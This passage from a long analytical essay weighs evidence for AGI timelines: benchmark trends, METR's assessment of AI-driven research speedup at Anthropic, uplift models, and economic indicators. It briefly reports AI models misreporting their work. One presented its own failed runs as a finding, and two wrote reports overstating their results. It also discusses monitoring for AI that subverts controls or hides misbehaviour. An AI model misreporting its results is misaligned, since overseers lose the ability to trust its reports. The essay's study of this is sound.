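| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: 5 hours | 5.1 | October 2028 | July 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, about September 2026: 40 hours | 2.1 | November 2027 | May 2027 |

The predicted date has moved almost a year earlier in less than a year if we assume the slower doubling time, but has hardly moved if we assume the faster one. The recent data therefore fit a doubling time of four months or slightly less. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during that period.

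The projected date depends as much on the starting point as on the rate. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the four-month trend reaches a working month in October 2027. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, the trend should have reached that length in July 2026.

Even a correct extrapolation would only predict when AI will succeed half the time at month-long technical tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% horizon, so reaching 80% success on the same tasks would take another eight months at the faster rate. METR expects horizons in other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single length of software task marks the arrival of AGI.

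### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation differently, by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model uses all the scores together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI's ability. Two AIs that never took the same test can then be compared through other AIs that took both tests. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still measure differences between AIs.

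In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead. Astra's score was 169. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The rise from 169 to 174 took about two months, while at the earlier rate it would have taken about four.

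This means that AI is now improving faster only if every point represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that going from 169 to 174 is as large an improvement as going from 130 to 135. The objection applies to time horizons too, as Fithian's result shows. It undermines claims that AI is some measurable distance from AGI, since no score on the index corresponds to AGI. We can still rank models and notice when a score breaks with its own past trend.

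Combining benchmarks also can't remove a bias that most of them share. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and AI companies have deliberately trained their models. Some benchmarks also have more basic flaws. Of eight that Epoch AI had recently reviewed by October, it verified one, judged three flawed and had too little information about the other four.

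### How long a hard test stays hard

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, intended to stay difficult for AI for some time. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the increase averages three points a month.

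A test distinguishes best between AIs that get about half of it right. At scores around 8%, a difference of a point or two may be luck. Near the top, a growing share of the answers marked wrong may reflect errors in the answer key, so further gains become hard to interpret. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from near the bottom of this range towards the top in under two years. Its makers have released a refined version with 1,000 questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on that by October 2026, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

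The exam has lost even more of its value as a sign of AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the model that scored 74% and five others on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In early 2025, someone could reasonably have expected an AI with that score to be able to do most office work.

### The objection that benchmarks measure what is easy to score

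In Epoch AI's first round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person would have had to correct or reject the work every time. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. The sample is small and comes from one organisation, but a multiple-choice exam would not have caught that mistake. The models have also made progress. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

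Some of METR's new tasks require judgment, and the results are similar. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below" it. These verdicts are hard to reconcile, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

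The largest reported gap is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons inferred from the Epoch index with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. The index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The fairer ratios, which compare the same models, are 33 and 41.

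Part of the gap may arise because some of the tasks that employees set are impossible. If 15% of them are, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with k = 1, this would make the 80% horizon a quarter as long, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about eightfold. Naam also inferred the 26.7 hours from the index; METR did not measure it.

A constant gap would only delay progress on real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, AI's time horizon on real work would trail its horizon on METR's tasks by about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, dates extrapolated from benchmarks will be wrong by years. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the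 gap is widening, but anyone who uses METR's trend to predict when AGI will arrive now has to explain why the horizon on real work should catch up.

### What the Riemann proof adds

The best reply to complaints about benchmarks is that AI has done things no benchmark tested. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

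Two common explanations for high scores do not apply to the proof. Claude could not have memorised the answer, because none existed, and no examiner had set the problem at a level that AI could manage. The proof also makes it hard to maintain that language models only rearrange what people have already worked out, since mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years without success.

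But the objection about scoring remains despite the proof. Proving theorems is perhaps the easiest kind of work to score, since a computer can check with certainty whether each step follows. Companies can train AI to do it by rewarding every correct proof. They can't do this nearly as well for choosing a research direction, where a good decision may take years to show results and people may never agree that it was good. The proof is strong evidence about how capable AI can become when it can check its own work, but much weaker evidence about work it can't check.

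It also doesn't show how often AI succeeds. A time horizon is calculated from failures as well as successes, but the public hears mainly about the famous problems that AI solved. Claude also had help from Alpöge, who guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

How much the proof should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. Legg's "full AGI" includes exceptional intellectual feats, so the proof is direct evidence about one of the hardest parts of that definition. It provides little evidence about Newman's AGI, which covers almost the whole economy, and progress on checkable problems is also consistent with Newman's slow scenario. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition between these two, under which AGI is AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on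 a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it often performs at expert level but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### Tests proposed as decisive

Some researchers have looked for a single test that would settle whether an AI is generally intelligent. ARC-AGI-3 is one candidate, because its unfamiliar environments should make memorised knowledge less useful. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% with the more favourable setup, but it failed Epoch AI's office tasks. Either those tasks need something besides general intelligence, such as knowledge of how a particular workplace operates, or ARC-AGI-3 does not measure all of general intelligence.

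Hassabis's "Einstein Test", which requires deriving general relativity from what people knew by 1911, is much harder. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article about Hassabis, a version from February 2026 required deriving the discoveries Einstein published in 1905 from what people knew by 1901. The two tests are quite different because by 1911 physicists already had special relativity, and Einstein had published the starting point for general relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

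Either version would be difficult to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so an AI might fail because it had too little training data. It might also pass because later material leaked into that data, such as a modern preface in a scanned edition of an old book. The examiners also know the answer, so their prompts could help the AI. If they ask for a theory of gravity that is consistent with special relativity, they have given it the question, and recognising that question was part of Einstein's achievement.

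Passing the test would also be strong evidence that AGI is near, but failing it would be only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of passing by 2028 if AGI is near and a 1% chance if it isn't. For someone who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, a pass would raise that to about 90%, while a failure would lower it only to 26%. Failure is weak evidence because a generally intelligent system could easily fail, as almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have.

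The test would be more useful if it used many discoveries and several cut-off years. The February version already has several targets, including special relativity and the explanations of Brownian motion and the photoelectric effect. If researchers added dozens of lesser discoveries by ordinary scientists, they could measure how often an AI succeeds, and a low rate would count against the claim as well.

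## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts that put AGI only a year or two away mostly depend on AI taking over the work of improving AI. If that has begun, benchmark scores should start rising faster, and AGI dates extrapolated from past trends will be too late. If it hasn't, progress depends on how quickly companies can add researchers and chips, and forecasts of AGI in 2027 lose most of their support.

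Outsiders see little of this, because the best evidence is in the AI companies' private records. The companies also use their newest models before anyone else does. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can be helping to build its successor while the public still has the previous generation. In autumn 2026, METR got an unusually close look at one of these companies.

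### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

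In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which came out a week after the investigation ended, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that a computer can grade.

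The measured part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Main analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

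The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A one-point gain does not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the index, so the estimate of how much faster Anthropic is moving depends partly on how the index is scaled.

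METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison with those developers could be misleading instead. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), with only public models one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then went on as before. Including recent unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

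Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, a new kind of model that people had developed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

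If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.72 times the old pace and everything else adds 0.18. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, AI adds only 0.32. The claim that AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic is therefore stronger than METR's, because it assumes that the central estimate is right and that AI caused the whole increase.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

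### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

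The reason for the redaction is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up its research, a description of it would help rivals, and anyone worried about an intelligence explosion should not want it to spread. But readers have to trust METR on the central question. Without the redacted evidence, they have only an index whose results range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

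There are some reasons to trust it. METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, and kept control of its conclusions. The result also went against what several people close to the work had expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR also disclosed reasons for caution. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies for access, which it could lose by criticizing them. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

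The assessment also made it possible to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

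From figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably imagine 1.4. Anthropic was open about its uncertainty, and Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests were saturating. But the public could not tell how close the best guess was to a factor of 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

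A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches it when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Just before METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company can have financial reasons to lean either way on such a question, so its exact wording matters.

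### Why a faster coder need not mean faster research

Several numbers in this debate measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work. An uplift of 4 in coding, an uplift of 4 in research and a fourfold increase in the pace of AI progress are very different claims.

Besides writing code, researchers choose ideas, design experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. Suppose a researcher spends 30% of the week coding and AI makes that part ten times faster. The week's work then takes 73% as long as before, so the researcher's overall uplift is about 1.4.

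This calculation wrongly assumes that people keep doing the same work. One researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, but now they try far more ideas. Faster coding can therefore help more than you would expect from the 30%. But the extra experiments need chips to run on, and running more of them doesn't guarantee a useful result.

Cotra works through how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. The argument has three steps.

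1. Better AI comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of progress. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a factor of 2 to 3.

2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that

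   speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. So for a speedup of between two and three times, the uplift has to be between 4 and 9.

3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace requires more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the uplift needed today is 10.

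A tenfold uplift would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. That is a much stronger condition than giving each of them nine assistants, who would need instructions and get in each other's way.

The same reasoning in reverse explains how large claims about staff can fit modest claims about progress. Greenblatt's version of the model gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

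speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

An uplift of 4 then makes algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast. If algorithms contribute two-thirds of progress, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast. So Anthropic could truthfully have said both that AI had quadrupled its employees' productivity and that its research was not yet twice as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's equation to challenge METR's 80% figure. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is not the same as the compute used for experiments. When Tadepalli counts the additional experiment compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

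For example, if labour and experiment compute both rise fourfold, algorithms improve four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make them improve only 2.1 times as fast, an increase of 1.1 rather than 3, so it accounts for a little under 40% of the acceleration. METR's figure could still be right in a different sense, because Anthropic might not have wanted the extra compute without AI to use it. The distinction matters because, if much of the acceleration depends on experiment compute, a shortage of chips would slow it down, and so would a rule limiting how many chips a company may use for research.

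### Trials, surveys and counts of code

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly allow or forbid AI on each of a developer's tasks and compare how long the tasks take. When METR did this in early 2025, the developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of about 0.84.

Lifland and colleagues report that a later round found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low. Developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part, since they would have had to do half the work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. As AI improves, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so the best method is becoming harder to use as the question becomes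 urgent.

A cheaper substitute is to read the records of work people have done with AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its own technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared this with the time people spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks on which people used AI, presumably because they expected it to help, and they might never have done some of those tasks without it. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on uplift than to an average.

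Surveys are even easier to run. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, the geometric mean of the staff's answers was a fourfold uplift. By October, employees who voted in informal Slack polls put the uplift from the company's best internal model at about twelvefold on average. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, badly framed questions and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

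Cotra notes that the figure of 12 from the October polls fits surprisingly well with the tenfold uplift that METR's result seems to require. But the required uplift could plausibly be much higher or lower, so the polls would also have been consistent with many estimates other than METR's. In the simple models above, an uplift of 12 would raise the overall pace to between 2.2 and 2.9 times the old one, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

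Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows that employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity depend heavily on how they interpret the question. On a strict reading, an uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical employees had no AI but did all their work, meetings as well as coding, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful. An employee who answers "4" may only mean that a typical piece of code now takes a quarter of the time.

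Counting lines of code avoids relying on opinions, but AI can produce a lot of code that nobody needs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to measure the whole of research instead. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This share is a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the true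 effect could be larger. The ratings come from the kind of system they are meant to assess, and outsiders can't repeat them.

### Giving AI the whole research problem

All these methods measure how much AI helps people. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI could do research without them.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October, asked models to invent a training method as good as one recently developed by human researchers, which the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their scores are hard to interpret. This problem will recur because each such test needs a discovery too recent for the latest models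 to have seen.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions then judged the results and rejected both.

Two questions and one training method are a very small sample, and companies were using stronger models internally by the autumn. But the AI did the engineering well and failed at having good ideas and judging results, which is where the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected failures. These failures don't contradict METR's findings. An AI that can't complete a project on its own can still save a researcher days of work on every experiment, and METR's account of Anthropic is mainly about that kind of help.

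The difference matters for the intelligence explosion, though, because any work that still needs people limits how much AI research can speed up. A test like Epoch AI's would be the better warning that this limit is disappearing, and a model that matched the human method without having seen it would be strong evidence for short timelines.

### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project uses uplift to forecast its coding milestone, the Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI adds. In their simplest model, this quantity doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20:

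months to wait = doubling time × log₂(19 / (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table compares this with a faster and a slower case.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months to wait | Automated Coder |
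|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.1 | 5 months | 7.6 | 38 | October 2029 |

The faster case assumes that Anthropic's staff reported their coding uplift accurately. In surveys, the uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. The slower case starts from an uplift within the range METR found in its later trial.

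Nearly all of the spread comes from disagreement about how large the uplift was in August. The first and last rows are 29 months apart. They would still be more than 24 months apart if both used a doubling time of five months, because going from 1.1 to 4 takes almost five doublings. Nobody has measured uplift well enough to say which figure was closer to the truth. The uplift chosen as the endpoint matters less. In the group's full model, the median uplift for an Automated Coder is 32 instead of 20, and using 32 would delay Kokotajlo's date by less than four months.

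If employees exaggerate, the reported uplift will be too high, but the doubling time may still be right. Suppose they always report three times the true gain. A reported uplift of 4 (a gain of 3) then means a true uplift of 2 (a gain of 1), but the doubling time is unchanged because both gains grow at the same rate. Lifland and colleagues rely on this when they take the growth rate from surveys whose uplift figures they distrust. The method fails if people exaggerate more as AI becomes more exciting, because the true doubling time is then longer than the reported one. If it were a year, an uplift of 2 in August would put the Automated Coder in November 2030.

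METR's assessment mainly affects the starting point. If Cotra's rough figure of 10 is right and applies to coding, a five-month doubling time from October 2026 implies an Automated Coder around the end of March 2027. That helps explain why the AI Futures Project's November forecasts moved to 2027. But the figure of 10 depends on several assumptions about compute, labour and ideas, and on an estimate that could be 1.3 or 3, so it is weak support for a date only months away.

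The model's predictions can be checked fairly soon. On Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift should reach 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June. If a sound measurement that summer still showed an uplift of 2, the trend would have broken, regardless of benchmark results.

### Better measurements

Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research would require data that companies do not routinely publish. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) proposed fourteen metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does, some track how fast AI progresses, and others track whether people can still oversee the work.

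| Metric | What it would help to show | How hard it is for a company | Who else could use or collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people and AI | What AI can do on real research tasks | Hard | |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they are | Easy | Outside researchers could design them |
| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks people have stopped doing | Moderate | Outsiders could build the tracking software |
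| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Fairly easy | Outsiders could estimate it |
| Distribution of computing power | What the company is using its chips for | Fairly easy | Governments, in confidence; outsiders could estimate it |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to machines | Fairly easy | Governments, in confidence |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How much authority people have handed over | Feasible now | Governments, in confidence |
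| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Whether AI is working against its overseers | Moderate | Governments, in confidence |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors people missed | Hardest | |

No single metric is enough to show whether AI is speeding up AI research. For example, capital's share of spending would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. If the number of researchers also fell and progress sped up, replacement would be the better explanation. Chan and colleagues describe a more worrying combination, in which companies use AI for more of their important decisions while reviewers find more defects in the AI's work.

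They also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. AI may speed up safety research less, because safety work is harder to score. A system that hides its misbehaviour can make safety look better when it is getting worse. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research but did not speed up safety research, a single figure for the whole company would not show that safety was falling behind. METR would have had some evidence on this if Anthropic had kept the check on how it divided its computing power.

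Anthropic's September post covers three of the same subjects: how much of the research AI leads, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor these numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies send governments confidential reports of the details they consider too sensitive to publish. Governments could then release totals for the whole industry. A government could also see whether research was accelerating at several companies at once, without showing any of them how a rival had sped up its work.

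## Reading revenue, jobs and market prices

Company sales, employment and market prices are much better evidence of AI that people already use than of AI that is about to arrive. They might still show that AI was about to take over most cognitive work, and they are mostly public, unlike the AI companies' records of their own research.

One reason is that a job can survive even when AI does most of it. An accountant whose software handles 90% of the tasks is still needed for the other 10%. Another is that fast growth can start small. If AI added 0.5% to a country's output this year and its contribution doubled every year, four years later it would add 8%, but this year would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year. An economy could therefore look normal until shortly before AI transformed it, just as it would if AGI were decades away.

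### Slow diffusion as a testable prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow diffusion in four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products around it, individuals start to use them, and finally organizations and laws adapt. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan matches each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for capabilities, uplift studies for products, surveys for early use, and economic statistics for adaptation. If they are right, benchmark results will change quickly and economic statistics will change over decades.

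The slides also show how far apart the stages can be. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Narayanan puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI makes those hours 25% more productive. These figures are now old, and Todd estimates that at the end of 2025 people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help. This suggests that use has grown, though tasks and hours are different measures.

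In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who see rapid diffusion are often looking at deployment, meaning how many people could use a capability if they wanted to. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT's early growth also slowed sharply, and it apparently took about another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but for many this meant transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

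This account would be much less plausible if productivity or employment changed sharply within a year or two of a jump in capability. A jump in capability alone doesn't count against it, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". For the same reason, slow effects are poor evidence that AGI is far off.

The main reply is that AI could transform AI research first. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether AI has to learn from real-world failures, as self-driving cars did, which would tie its progress to the speed of adoption. Cotra worries that companies will instead use AI mainly for AI and hardware research. They would earn just enough from customers to keep going, and would put off difficult products, such as a personal assistant, until much better AI made them easy to build. Narayanan thinks this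 is unlikely because he expects much of the learning to require deployment.

The evidence so far fits Cotra's order of events slightly better. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Todd saw no large effect on GDP or employment. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect AI companies to be early users of their own tools, and a twofold speedup is far from an explosion. They argue that even self-improving AI could not overcome external obstacles, such as regulation, through better design. They add in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

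Narayanan has also said that his view would change considerably if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Products of this kind exist, but the models that Epoch AI tested on its own office work still needed people to correct them.

### Revenue as an indicator

Revenue is harder to fake than a benchmark score, because customers only pay for a product they think is worth the money. It also reflects messy work that no benchmark includes. Lifland and colleagues therefore used revenue in August 2026 as one of three ways to forecast the Automated Coder, alongside time horizons and uplift.

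The forecasters found that the leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extended this relationship to guess what revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. Because revenue is tied to capability instead of to the calendar, the forecast changes if, say, a shortage of data centres slows progress. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold.

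A simplified version shows which guess matters most:

years to wait = log(revenue at the milestone / revenue today) / log(yearly growth factor)

If revenue keeps growing sixfold a year, it will reach ten times today's level in 1.3 years and a hundred times in 2.6 years. A tenfold error in the threshold therefore moves the date by only about 15 months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, reaching the same two thresholds would take 3.3 and 6.6 years, so the forecast depends mostly on whether growth continues at its current rate.

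Revenue can also rise without any change in capability. A company will sell more if it shifts chips from research to customers or finds better uses for an old model. If a company instead kept its best AI for its own researchers, its revenue would not reflect the development that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out chip allocation and changes in profit margins.

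The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. The agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had reached it.

Revenue should become more informative with time, because rapid growth cannot continue for long in an otherwise ordinary economy. A company with annual sales of $50 billion that grew sixfold every year would have sales of $10.8 trillion after three years, about a third of the US economy. Either growth slows well before then or AI is replacing a large part of human work. The growth so far is compatible with a very successful software industry, but several more years of sixfold growth would be strong evidence for transformative AI.

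### Jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, then compared employment in the more and less exposed groups.

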